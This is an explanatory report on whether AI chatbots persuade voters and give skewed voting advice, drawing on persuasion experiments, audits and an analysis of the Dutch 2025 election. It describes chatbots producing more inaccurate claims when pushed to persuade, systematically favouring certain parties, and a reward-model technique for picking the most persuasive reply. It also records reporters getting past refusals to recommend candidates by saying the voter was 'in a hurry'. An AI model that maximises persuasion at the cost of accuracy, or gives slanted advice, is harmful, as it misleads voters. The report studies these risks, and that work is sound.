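More than a month after the American conversations, 84% of participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues compared each person's shift right after the conversation with the shift that remained at follow-up, and found that about a third of the immediate change persisted (0.34, range 0.23 to 0.44). At that rate, about 1 point of the original 2.9-point gap would remain.

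This method cannot separate the chatbot's influence from other causes. If filling in the survey led someone to change their mind, and the change lasted, it also raises the estimate. The researchers think this is unlikely to matter much, because only about eight minutes of conversation separated the first two measurements.

Comparing the two groups directly at the follow-up is a more demanding test, and the results were mixed. The gap in candidate preference was about a quarter of its original size and could have been due to chance. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her, but the corresponding difference for Trump had disappeared. Lin and colleagues note that the experiment had too few people to measure such small effects reliably. There was no follow-up in Canada or Poland, where the initial effects were larger.

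*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger British project, provides better evidence that some of the effect lasts. A month after people had discussed a policy with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, so an initial shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. The effect of the slanted conversations about social media described earlier had faded to a similar degree after several weeks, and then faded further. A month is therefore probably too early to tell how much of the effect is permanent, but it is long enough that a conversation during a campaign can still matter on election day.

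### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues studied which features make a chatbot persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, from housing to national security. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the chatbot's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This figure is the full effect of one chatbot, unlike the gaps in the table above, because it comes from a comparison with that control group.

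The researchers then varied the chatbots' size, training and instructions, and the information they had about the user.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | +1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several possible replies, open models | +2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | +0.6 |
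| Further training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Information about the user | +0.4 |

The first row compares larger models with smaller ones, since larger models generally take more computing power to train. Larger models were clearly more persuasive when the researchers gave all the models the same further training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the link between size and persuasiveness was too weak to distinguish from chance. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although both are thought to be considerably larger. It was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which is thought to be the same size. An ordinary product update can therefore make a chatbot more persuasive, perhaps without the company intending it.

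The researchers tried two kinds of further training to make models more persuasive. First, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations, which barely helped. Second, they used 56,283 conversations to train a separate *reward model* to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Such a small model can run on a laptop, so a campaign could build a persuasive chatbot without a large company's help and without being bound by its safeguards.

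The researchers compared eight strategies for instructing the chatbot. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that political campaigners and psychologists have developed did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a long and sympathetic exchange of personal experiences.

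Personalisation added the least, with no method adding more than 1 point. The researchers gave some chatbots the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to deliver a generic message and ignore the person's concerns, and found no significant loss of persuasion. But that estimate is imprecise and compatible with a loss of up to 6 points out of 10.

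Studies agree less on whether conversation itself helps. Hackenburg and colleagues' British study found that talking to a chatbot was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study had a far larger sample, but its conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so some of their advantage over the short message may come from people reading more arguments.

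### More facts, more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. The strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other strategies.

The researchers also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal information. It would move people 15.9 points instead of 9.4, and 26.5 points if they initially disagreed with it. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. At 0.3 points each, the extra 16.5 claims would account for about 5 of the additional 6.5 points.

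This is a correlation, and a chatbot that makes more claims may also argue better in other ways. Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by forbidding some chatbots to use them. The gap between the two candidates' chatbots fell from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and to about 2 in Poland. But the instruction also ruled out reasoning and counterevidence, and one reviewer called it "extremely lobotomizing". The messages relied on metaphors, such as Carney as a captain steering a ship through rough water. The experiment shows that people respond to reasoned arguments with facts in them, but it doesn't show how much the facts contribute on their own.

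Unfortunately, the changes that added facts also tended to make chatbots less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims in the British conversations were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. The share fell when the most persuasive models received the most persuasive instruction:

| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, told to use facts |
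|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

Picking the most persuasive replies also lowered accuracy, by about 2 percentage points in the open models. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower than the older one's. In the most persuasive combination, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. That chatbot also made four times as many claims, so a user would hear six to seven inaccurate ones per conversation instead of about one.

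But false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also added no persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both projects, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The more likely explanation is that a model asked for more and more evidence runs out of solid facts and produces weaker ones. The chatbot that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested had instructions not to deceive anyone, and it still changed many people's minds.

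The trade-off means that a long list of reasons for a party isn't evidence that the recommendation is sound, and may be a sign that it is unsound, especially if the voter keeps asking for more reasons.

### Which side gets the errors

Lin and colleagues also had an AI fact-checker rate their chatbots' messages from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Messages supporting Trump scored about 22 points lower than those supporting Harris. The right-wing candidate's chatbot was also less accurate in Canada, by about 5 points, and in Poland, by about 6. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sides on psychedelic drugs. The less accurate chatbots were not more persuasive.

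The American gap also appeared when the researchers had 12 other models write an opening reply to 400 of the participants. Every model was less accurate when arguing for Trump. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute such differences to imbalances in what the models "know" that persist even when the models are told to be truthful.

The fact-checker also lowered scores for one-sidedness, not just for false statements. It gave 0 to a passage that praised Harris as transparent and ethical, partly because the passage was subjective and one-sided. It marked down an argument for Trump's education policy because the argument left out criticism of the policy. If the fact-checker was stricter about one-sidedness in messages for Trump, that would widen the gap.

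To check for political bias, the researchers asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans about its verdicts on 80 messages, and on average the group agreed with every one. But they saw each verdict before giving their own judgment, which may have made them more likely to accept it. The gap in the American experiment is well supported, but its exact size is less certain.

### Compared with expert humans

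Earlier AI systems were about as persuasive as ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and others, 2026) compared newer systems with skilled human persuaders. In its first study, people discussed social and political issues in writing with either an AI or a human. The humans were randomly chosen online workers, the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament, or elite debaters, including four world champions and 11 continental champions. The AI moved people's opinions further than even the debaters did.

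Hackenburg and colleagues had suggested in the earlier project that AI might overtake even elite human persuaders, because it can supply large amounts of information almost instantly. Written conversation suits a chatbot, which can produce a detailed paragraph in seconds while a person is still typing. A debater on a stage or a canvasser at the door can also use their voice, face and physical presence. The results therefore apply to chat windows, where voters meet chatbots, but do not show that an AI would win an in-person debate.

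### From the experiment to the polling station

All these results come from people who agreed to take part in a study. A reviewer of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* objected that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot on a survey platform may be unusually open to its arguments. The researchers agreed that the effects may be larger among such people, and that getting voters, particularly supporters of the other side, to talk to a campaign's chatbot would be a major challenge.

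Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that long conversations full of information persuade best, but that few people may want to have them in everyday life. Their participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so payment alone did not keep them there. However, they had set time aside for a survey, with nothing else competing for their attention.

This objection applies more strongly to a campaign's chatbot than to voting advice, because a voter who asks ChatGPT whom to vote for has started the conversation and wants the answer. Such voters may also be easier to persuade than average. In exploratory analyses, Lin and colleagues found larger effects among Canadians who trusted AI more and smaller effects among older Poles, and people who consult chatbots about elections are mostly young. But voters can also ask a real chatbot for the case against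 its recommendation, or put the same question to another one, whereas the experiments used a chatbot instructed to argue for one side throughout.

What people expect from the chatbot also matters. In the American experiment, the researchers told people beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained its real instructions only afterwards, although Nature Asia describes the participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. This neutral framing brings the experiment closer to ordinary voting advice, where users expect an impartial answer. A chatbot openly labelled as a campaign's would probably have less effect, since a warning about persuasion roughly halved the effect in the experiments described earlier.

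The other main objection is that Lin and colleagues measured survey answers rather than votes. Someone who moves from 100 to 98 on a preference scale will still vote for the same candidate. When a reviewer raised this, they replied that the chatbots also affected answers to a separate question about how people would vote if the election were held that day. They deliberately did not measure real votes. For ethical reasons, they told participants about the chatbot's instructions before the election so that the experiment would not influence the result.

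Opinions may also be a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people and measured real behaviour as well as attitudes. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes more also changed behaviour more.

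That result shows that chatbots can get people to act, as well as change their survey answers. But it also suggests that a shift of 5 or 10 points in stated preference could overstate or understate the number of people who would vote differently. Signing a petition is also easier than changing a vote, because it takes a few seconds and the person can do it while the argument is still fresh. A voter usually has days or weeks to forget the conversation, hear from the other side or talk to someone they trust.

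## Could slanted advice change the result of an election?

Slanted advice can change an election only if enough voters ask for it, enough of them follow it, and the errors mostly favour the same party. Multiplying these quantities gives a rough estimate of the effect:

**Votes gained by a party = votes cast × share of voters who ask × share of those who follow × net skew**

Voters "follow" a chatbot's advice only if they would vote for a different party had it named a different one. The net skew is how much more often chatbots recommend the party to these voters than accurate advice would. In a town with 1,000 voters, if 100 ask a chatbot, 20 of them follow its advice and the net skew is 20 percentage points, the party gains four votes.

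### How much is known about each term

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people ask chatbots for voting advice. About 3% of American adults and 7% of Scots said they had asked for help deciding how to vote, and 10% of Dutch citizens said they were likely to ask for some kind of political advice.

Company data, which count conversations instead of people, seem to suggest much lower figures. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week. Someone asked whom or what to vote for in 0.01% of them, or about 25 conversations. If a typical user has 20 conversations a week (an invented figure), about 0.2% of users asked that week. Over an eight-week campaign, up to 1.6% would ask if different people asked each week.

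*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* gives a similar rate. Under its narrower definition, politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, and 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation, or 0.015% of the total. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in September. All these figures cover only Claude, and people may use ChatGPT differently.

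Nobody has measured how many people follow a chatbot's voting advice. The best substitute is a British trial by Germann and colleagues of a traditional voting tool. Using the tool raised actual votes for the party it ranked first by 1.6 percentage points overall, which could be due to chance, and by 6.7 points among undecided voters. These figures somewhat understate the "follow" term, because some users would have voted for that party anyway. A chatbot could have more influence than a voting tool, since it can argue for its recommendation and answer objections. But in Verasight's American poll, 38% were completely uncomfortable with using a chatbot to choose a candidate.

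Researchers have measured the skew, but never in real voters' conversations. The German study by Atkinson and Saproza comes closest. If every respondent had followed Gemini's advice, the AfD's share would have risen by about 14 points, from 15% to 29%. It would have risen by about 4 points if they had all followed the proximity model, so the skew accounts for only the other 10.

In the Dutch audit, the PVV came first about 23 percentage points more often than it should have. But the audit used the same number of voter profiles for every party, so the skew among actual voters could be larger or smaller.

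### The Dutch election of October 2025

Dutch voters cast 10,571,990 valid votes for the 150 seats in parliament, according to Staatscourant's *Model P 22-1, Proces-verbaal van het centraal stembureau met de uitslag* (2025). That is one seat for about every 70,480 votes, or 0.67% of the total. The progressive liberal party D66 came first with 1,790,634 votes, 29,668 more than the PVV's 1,760,966. The gap was 0.28% of all valid votes, and both parties won 26 seats. Coming first still matters because, by convention, the largest party leads the first attempt to form a government.

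The table applies the formula to this election. All three cases are illustrations.

| Case | Ask | Follow | Net skew | Votes gained | Compared with one seat | Compared with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 5% | 10 points | 1,600 (0.015%) | 0.02 times | 0.05 times |
| Illustrative | 10% | 20% | 20 points | 42,300 (0.4%) | 0.6 times | 1.4 times |
| High | 20% | 30% | 30 points | 190,300 (1.8%) | 2.7 times | 6.4 times |

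The high case is 120 times the low one, although no single term differs between them by more than a factor of about seven. In the low case, the party gains fewer than 3,715 votes, which is the number of counting errors that officials corrected after the election, according to *Data-analyse* (2026), an annex to the official evaluation. The high case would require nearly a third of users to let an extremely skewed chatbot decide their vote.

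The current evidence suggests an effect between the low and the illustrative case. If 7% of voters asked a chatbot for advice, as in Scotland, 7% of those followed it, as among undecided British voters, and the advice was skewed by 15 points, a party would gain about 7,800 votes. That is a ninth of a seat and about a quarter of the gap between D66 and the PVV. The inputs come from different countries and partly from a different kind of tool, so this estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

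The formula also treats the three terms as independent, which they may not be. If the people who follow the advice are mostly those who give the chatbot little information, and its advice is more skewed in those cases, the true effect would be larger than an estimate based on averages.

The PVV would have needed 29,669 more votes to finish first if it gained them only from parties other than D66, but 14,835 would have been enough if they all came from D66, because each one would also have lowered D66's total. Given the vacuum cleaner effect, the PVV's gains would have come mainly from other right-wing parties, while D66 would have lost votes mainly to GroenLinks-PvdA.

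A seat can also depend on far fewer than 70,480 votes. Parties received one seat for every full 70,480 votes, which filled 139 seats and left 11. The electoral authorities awarded these one at a time, each to the party that would have the most votes per seat if it received the seat. For the last one, the Socialists (SP) would have averaged 66,528 votes per seat with three seats, and D66 would have averaged 66,320 with 27. If 564 SP voters had chosen D66 instead, D66 would have won that seat and become the only party with 27.

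The gain in the low case is nearly three times as large as that. So even a very small effect, whether from slanted advice or from bad weather in one city, could have moved a seat, but only if it involved the right two parties, and nobody could have known in advance which two.

### Why D66's victory settles nothing

D66 came first, although de León and colleagues wrote that it was among the parties that "barely appeared" in the chatbots' advice. The two parties that chatbots favoured did worse than polls had suggested. Reuters reported polls that put the PVV at 20% and GroenLinks-PvdA at 16% a week before the vote, but they received 16.7% and 12.8%.

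This rules out an effect large enough to outweigh everything else, but a smaller one could be hidden in the result. Suppose the illustrative case was correct and chatbots gave the PVV 42,300 votes that would otherwise have gone to parties other than D66. D66 still won by 29,668 votes, but without chatbots it would have won by about 72,000. The skew would have had to be 34 points, instead of 20, to put the PVV first.

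A PVV victory would have been equally poor evidence that chatbots were responsible. Debates, news and late decisions also shift votes in the last week of a campaign, and the polls may have been wrong. Chatbots can also give advice that differs from what the audit recorded. In a Dutch study that IO+ reported on before the election, ChatGPT recommended D66 because of the party's recent experience in government.

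### Where a small shift matters most

The Dutch system gives parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes, so a small shift in votes usually has a small effect. It can matter more for a party near the threshold for entering parliament, which is the 70,480 votes needed for one full seat. BIJ1, a small left-wing party, fell about 30,100 votes short, and New Social Contract (NSC) about 31,100. The gain in the illustrative case would have put either party into parliament. But chatbots often overlook small parties, so their advice is more likely to keep a small party out of parliament than to help it get in.

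Germany's threshold is much higher, at 5% of the vote. A party that falls from 5.1% to 4.9% normally loses all of its roughly 30 seats. The BSW narrowly missed the threshold in 2025, and Gemini hardly ever recommended it in the test by Atkinson and Saproza. But they used a model released after that election, so their results cannot show what advice voters got from chatbots at the time.

In a race between two candidates, every voter who switches from one to the other changes the margin by two votes. A shift of 0.4% of the vote could therefore reverse the result only if the margin was under 0.8 percentage points. Few races are that close, but when a country holds hundreds on the same day, some usually are.

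Local contests are probably the most exposed to slanted advice, because a larger share of voters may ask a chatbot for advice and a larger share of those who ask may follow it. Anthropic reports that users were far likelier to seek Claude's help with a decision in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests, as Mia Taylor did in Los Angeles. Voters in such contests often have no party loyalty to guide them and little news coverage to compare with the advice. In the persuasion experiments, a chatbot also moved opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure much further than preferences between Harris and Trump.

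Suppose 20,000 people vote in a local judicial election, 15% of them ask a chatbot, half of those follow its advice, and that advice favours one candidate by 30 points. That candidate gains 450 votes and the margin changes by 900, or 4.5 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but a skew this large is plausible in a race where the chatbot finds only a few web pages, most of them about one candidate.

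### The same error for millions of people

People have always taken bad voting advice from friends and relatives, but much of it cancels out because some of them favour the left and others the right. In the illustrative Dutch case, about 211,000 people follow the advice they receive. If each had instead asked a different friend, and every friend was equally likely to steer them towards either of two parties, one party would typically end up about 460 votes ahead (the square root of 211,000). If all the advice shared the same 20-point skew, the favoured party would end up 42,300 votes ahead.

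The strongest reason to treat chatbots differently from other sources of advice is that they could privately steer many voters towards the same parties. A few companies supply most of the answers, their models learn from much of the same text, and the chatbots tested by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens favoured the same two parties. Newspapers and television also reach millions, but everyone can see what they publish and the other side can reply. Chatbots give their recommendations in private, so a party that loses votes this way may never find out.

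Users may also trust a chatbot more than a newspaper whose politics they know. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used a nonpartisan chatbot for election information rated it trustworthy and unbiased, and reported stronger intentions to vote. Their trust may have been justified, since the developers built that chatbot to be neutral. It becomes a problem if people extend it to a skewed general-purpose chatbot. Many people are wary, though. In an AlgoSoc survey of Dutch citizens, 69.2% worried about others getting incorrect political information from AI.

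A company could also slant its chatbot on purpose. Velez and colleagues argue that this would be hard to do both effectively and secretly. The slant has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outsiders who regularly send it the same questions could detect a change. A broad push to the left or right would be even easier to spot because it would affect answers on many subjects. Users who noticed might also leave.

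These obstacles matter less for an accidental skew in voting advice. The company has no secret to keep, and a recommendation does not arouse suspicion when the user has asked for one. Audits can still find the skew, but the Dutch authority published its results only eight days before the election, after some people had presumably already taken the advice.

### Why the effect may be small

Campaigns spend heavily on trying to change votes and mostly fail. In *The minimal persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections* (2018), the American political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Velez and colleagues, including Kalla, cite this work and a 2023 follow-up in predicting that covert persuasion would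 have even less effect in a prominent election than in their own experiment. They also compare their result with the similarly small effects of campaign advertisements on opinions of candidates across 59 experiments.

This evidence suggests that most voters who already have a preference would ignore a chatbot that contradicted it. It is a weaker guide to how people respond when they ask for advice, because canvassers arrive uninvited and openly represent one side. The British voting-tool trial is closer to seeking advice, and the effect on undecided voters in that trial was clearly above zero. However, the poll published by caucusai suggested that undecided voters may be underrepresented among chatbot users.

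Voters also hear from many other sources before they vote. Someone who tries both StemWijzer and a chatbot, for instance, may notice that the results differ. The effect of advice received weeks before the election can fade, as the effects of persuasive conversations did. When voters get advice on the evening before the election, its effect has less time to fade and they have less time to hear from other sources.

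Errors can also cancel out between chatbots. In the BBC's Welsh test, ChatGPT and Grok steered the same fictional voter in opposite directions. The skew in the formula is therefore an average across chatbots, weighted by how many voters use each one. If 70% of users have a chatbot that favours a party by 10 points and 30% have one that disfavours it by 10, the net skew is only 4 points. Errors cancel out less where one product dominates or where, as in the Dutch audit, the chatbots favour the same party.

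Some errors also cancel out between parties. The Dutch chatbots favoured one party on the left and one on the right, so the two sides' total strength might have changed little even if many people had followed the advice. But votes would still have shifted within each side, away from parties such as the CDA. Velez and colleagues are sceptical of large effects, but they write that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

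### The study that would measure it

No published study appears to have linked the advice voters received from a chatbot to how they then voted. Anthropic's review of the midterms covers what people asked Claude, but not how they voted. Atkinson and Saproza had data on how their respondents voted, but Gemini gave its advice after the election and the respondents never saw it. The persuasion experiments before the American, Canadian and Polish elections measured how participants intended to vote.

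Researchers could measure how slanted advice affects votes by randomly assigning voters to two versions of the same chatbot shortly before an election. One would be the ordinary public version, and the other would also have verified information about every party's positions on the main issues, after tests had confirmed that this made its advice accurate. Participants would first answer the questions from a traditional voting tool, then ask their chatbot for advice, and report after the election how they had voted. Nobody would receive worse advice than the public version already gives.

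The researchers would also run each person's answers through the version that person did not use. They could then look only at people for whom the two versions recommended different parties, and compare the share in each group who voted for the ordinary version's choice. The difference would be the missing "follow" term.

If the versions disagreed for about a third of participants, as Gemini and the proximity model did in Germany, the study would need roughly 5,000 people to detect a "follow" term of 7% and about 60,000 to detect one of 2%. Adding a third group that received no advice would show whether accurate advice also changes votes.

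This kind of experiment cannot show how many people ask a chatbot for a voting recommendation in ordinary life, because the researchers tell every participant to ask. To find out, they would need a representative survey just after the election in which people say whether they asked and, if they agree, share the conversation. If 3% to 10% of voters ask, a survey of 10,000 would yield 300 to 1,000 conversations, enough to estimate how many people ask and which parties the chatbots recommended.

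## Should a chatbot refuse to say whom to vote for?

Companies could avoid giving skewed voting advice by having their chatbots refuse to give any. OpenAI tried this for the 2024 American election. Three days after the vote, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had worked to ensure ChatGPT did not "recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic included such a rule in its statement for the 2026 midterms. When NPR pressed five chatbots for recommendations before those elections, four produced lists of candidates.

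### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says ChatGPT should be objective by default and should not hide facts or viewpoints to nudge users in one direction. ChatGPT relies on data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that works with election officials, for deadlines and polling places. OpenAI also bans political advertising on its platform and mass-produced campaign messages. The company does not say whether ChatGPT may name a candidate for a voter who describes their views. Such a reply could count as objective if it applied the voter's own criteria correctly.

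OpenAI has also promised never to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the instructions a company adds to a conversation. That promise covers only deliberate slant, and the skews in the audits were probably accidental.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) sets a similar goal of balanced answers that help people reach their own conclusions. The company tests whether its models treat opposing views alike, so a model that defended one position at length and gave the other a single sentence would score badly. Two Claude models scored 95% and 96%. They also responded appropriately to at least 99.8% of 600 election-related requests, half of them harmful and half legitimate. These scores don't measure how often Claude names a candidate, or whether that candidate suits the voter.

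In the 1 September version of Claude's default instructions, published in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics and lets it decline to give a one-word answer about a contested figure. But a voter who asks which candidate fits their views is not asking for Claude's opinion, and the instructions contain no rule for that request.

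The other companies say less. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that Google's election page focuses on links to official sources. In June, Google's ordinary search still left out AI answers on elections, while Gemini answered election questions. Meta's election statement did not mention safeguards for its chatbot, Meta AI. Mistral had election rules and some safeguards, and Grok's developer, xAI, had no clear election policy.

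OpenAI and Anthropic also count refusals to discuss political topics against a model when they measure its political bias. Bernard questions this because a refusal does not obviously favour anyone, and links the choice to complaints from the American right about censorship. Uneven refusals can favour a side, though. In the Japanese audit, GPT-5 Mini refused voters with right-leaning opinions more often than those with left-leaning ones. But training a model to engage with almost every political question may make it harder to get it to refuse one kind consistently.

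### What the chatbots did

NPR's reporters posed as three New York voters: a liberal in Brooklyn who cared about abortion rights, a conservative in the west of the state who opposed gun regulations, and an independent in Brooklyn who worried about the cost of living. They asked five chatbots about the races for governor, attorney general, comptroller and the two houses of the state legislature. According to Bot Mutiny, all five declined at first. The reporters got around most of the refusals by saying that the voter was "in a hurry", and the chatbots gave lists of candidates after two or three prompts.

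| Chatbot | Company's position for the 2026 elections | Result in NPR's test |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Objective by default | Lists for the liberal and the conservative |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Balanced answers | Lists for the liberal and the conservative |
| Gemini (Google) | Links to official sources | No lists |
| Meta AI (Meta) | Nothing specific to the chatbot | Lists for the liberal and the conservative |
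| Grok (now owned by SpaceX) | No published policy | Lists for the liberal and the conservative |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | Election rules and some safeguards | Not tested |

The chatbots kept refusing in only seven of the 15 combinations of chatbot and voter. A published policy made no visible difference, since ChatGPT and Claude stopped refusing as often as Grok did. The test used only a few prompts in one state, so it shows that the refusals can fail but not how often they fail for real voters.

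No chatbot gave the independent voter a list of candidates, though she needed help the most. Her concern about prices didn't point to either party, while the other two voters could easily have guessed which party's candidates a chatbot would name.

Tim Chambers of Dewey Square Group, the consultancy behind the accuracy study described earlier, reviewed NPR's transcripts. Grok first refused to tell the user whom to vote for, then answered a slightly reworded follow-up with "a quick, simple list" of names. Chambers's team calls such answers "leaky refusals". Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time".

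OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately tried to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is partly fair, because the reporters kept going until they got names. But an ordinary voter might well mention being in a hurry, and doing so takes no technical skill. Anthropic said that Claude had framed its two lists as responses to the voters' criteria, and that the company had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve its replies to requests for voting advice. Meta pointed to the more than $30 billion it has spent on safety and security over the past decade, and SpaceX did not reply.

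In its answer, Anthropic rightly distinguishes endorsing a candidate, which expresses a preference, from matching candidates to a voter's criteria, which is roughly what a voting tool does. But this defence is sound only if the match is accurate, and a voter cannot easily check that from a quick list.

Refusal rates vary so much across other studies that no single figure describes a chatbot. In the Spanish audit, Gemini and two other chatbots refused nearly every request, while ChatGPT often recommended a party. Gemini also kept refusing in New York, yet it named a party for thousands of German survey respondents when Atkinson and Saproza asked it to. The models they tested usually recommended a party when pressed directly, and they use the term "soft censorship" for training that discourages an answer without ruling it out. A test that records only the first reply will miss recommendations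 that chatbots give only when pressed, and would put the refusal rate of every chatbot in NPR's test at 100%.

A chatbot that refuses to say whom to vote for but sometimes does so anyway may be worse than one that always refuses or one that gives carefully designed recommendations. Voters still get recommendations, but a company that officially gives no voting advice has little reason to test how good its advice is.

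### Four possible replies

The invented voter from the first section can show what the choices look like. This voter strongly favours better public services even if taxes rise, wants somewhat tighter limits on immigration and leans towards protecting the climate. Asked which of three parties to choose, a chatbot could reply in any of these ways:

| Behaviour | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't tell you whom to vote for. That decision is yours." |
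| Refuse and refer | "I can't recommend a party. This voting tool compares your views with every party's positions, and the election authority's website lists who is standing in your area." |
| Explain without ranking | "Party A would raise taxes to expand services, takes a middle position on immigration and puts the climate well ahead of growth. Party B would keep taxes and services near their current level, wants tighter limits on immigration and tries to balance climate and growth. Party C would cut taxes and services, wants very tight limits on immigration and puts growth first." |
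| Rank and show the reasoning | "Party A is closest to you, narrowly ahead of Party B. Party C is far behind. I counted taxes most because you said they matter most. Party B is closer to you on immigration and climate, so it would come first if immigration mattered more to you than I assumed." |

A plain refusal cannot misstate a party's position, but it gives the voter no help. The usefulness of a referral depends on the site it leads to. The explanation leaves the voter to weigh three issues across three parties, or across 15 in the Netherlands. The ranking makes that comparison for the voter and can go wrong at every step, but in this form the voter can see which assumption decided the result.

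The ChatGPT conversation with Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter described earlier, fell between explaining and ranking.

### Is refusing justified?

The case for refusal is that chatbots' advice is skewed, users cannot check it, the same errors reach many people, and better tools exist.

The Dutch audit is strong evidence of skew, but companies can measure it and try to reduce it. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) proposes that companies write internal policies on voting advice and that independent auditors check both the policies and the advice. Few voters would read the audits, but news coverage would give companies a reason to improve. Yamil Velez, the political scientist who led the eight-week experiment on covert slant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that chatbots should ideally use a curated and verified database of policy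 positions instead of drawing on the whole internet.

Better data may not be enough, since even wahl.chat, which relied on party programmes, often gave answers that differed from the parties' official ones. The evidence of skew therefore justifies refusing for now, but it would not justify refusal by a chatbot that passed a test like the Dutch one.

Even then, the advice would still be hard to check. Answers may depend on who is asking, so an audit cannot guarantee the quality of every reply. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes a research project on these differences. Its leaders think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias, but one of them, Adam Berinsky, warns voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

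A well-designed reply could still link to the relevant passage in each party's programme and state the weight it gave each issue, so that voters could check much of it. A company could also have the model ask the questions and explain the terms while an ordinary program calculates the ranking by a published formula, which would let voters check the result as they would check StemWijzer's. There is no evidence so far that the major chatbots work this way by default.

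A voter who gets a refusal often cannot tell whether it comes from a rule, the model's training or the way they phrased the question. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, praises Anthropic for publishing Claude's main instructions but points out that important parts remain unpublished.

The third claim, that the same errors reach many people, is why a company might hold a chatbot to a higher standard than a friend who gives bad advice. Erikson adds that many popular chatbots are American, so other countries have little control over a growing source of political guidance. But a refusal also affects everyone who asks. In the German test, Gemini's advice would have matched about half of voters more closely than their own vote did, and just over a tenth less closely. Refusing would have spared the second group a worse match but denied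 the first group a better one.

Those figures cover only three issues, and the same advice sent far too many people to the AfD. The German results could lead someone who cares mainly about individual voters to want Gemini to answer, and someone who cares mainly about parties competing on equal terms to want it to refuse. More accurate advice would narrow this disagreement because it would both help voters and reduce the skew.

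### When there is no better tool

Dutch and German voters lose little if a chatbot refers them to StemWijzer or the Wahl-O-Mat. Many other voters have no such tool, especially in local races. Claude's election banner for the American midterms links to TurboVote, which helps with registration, dates and polling places but does not match voters with candidates, so it doesn't help someone who asked whom to vote for.

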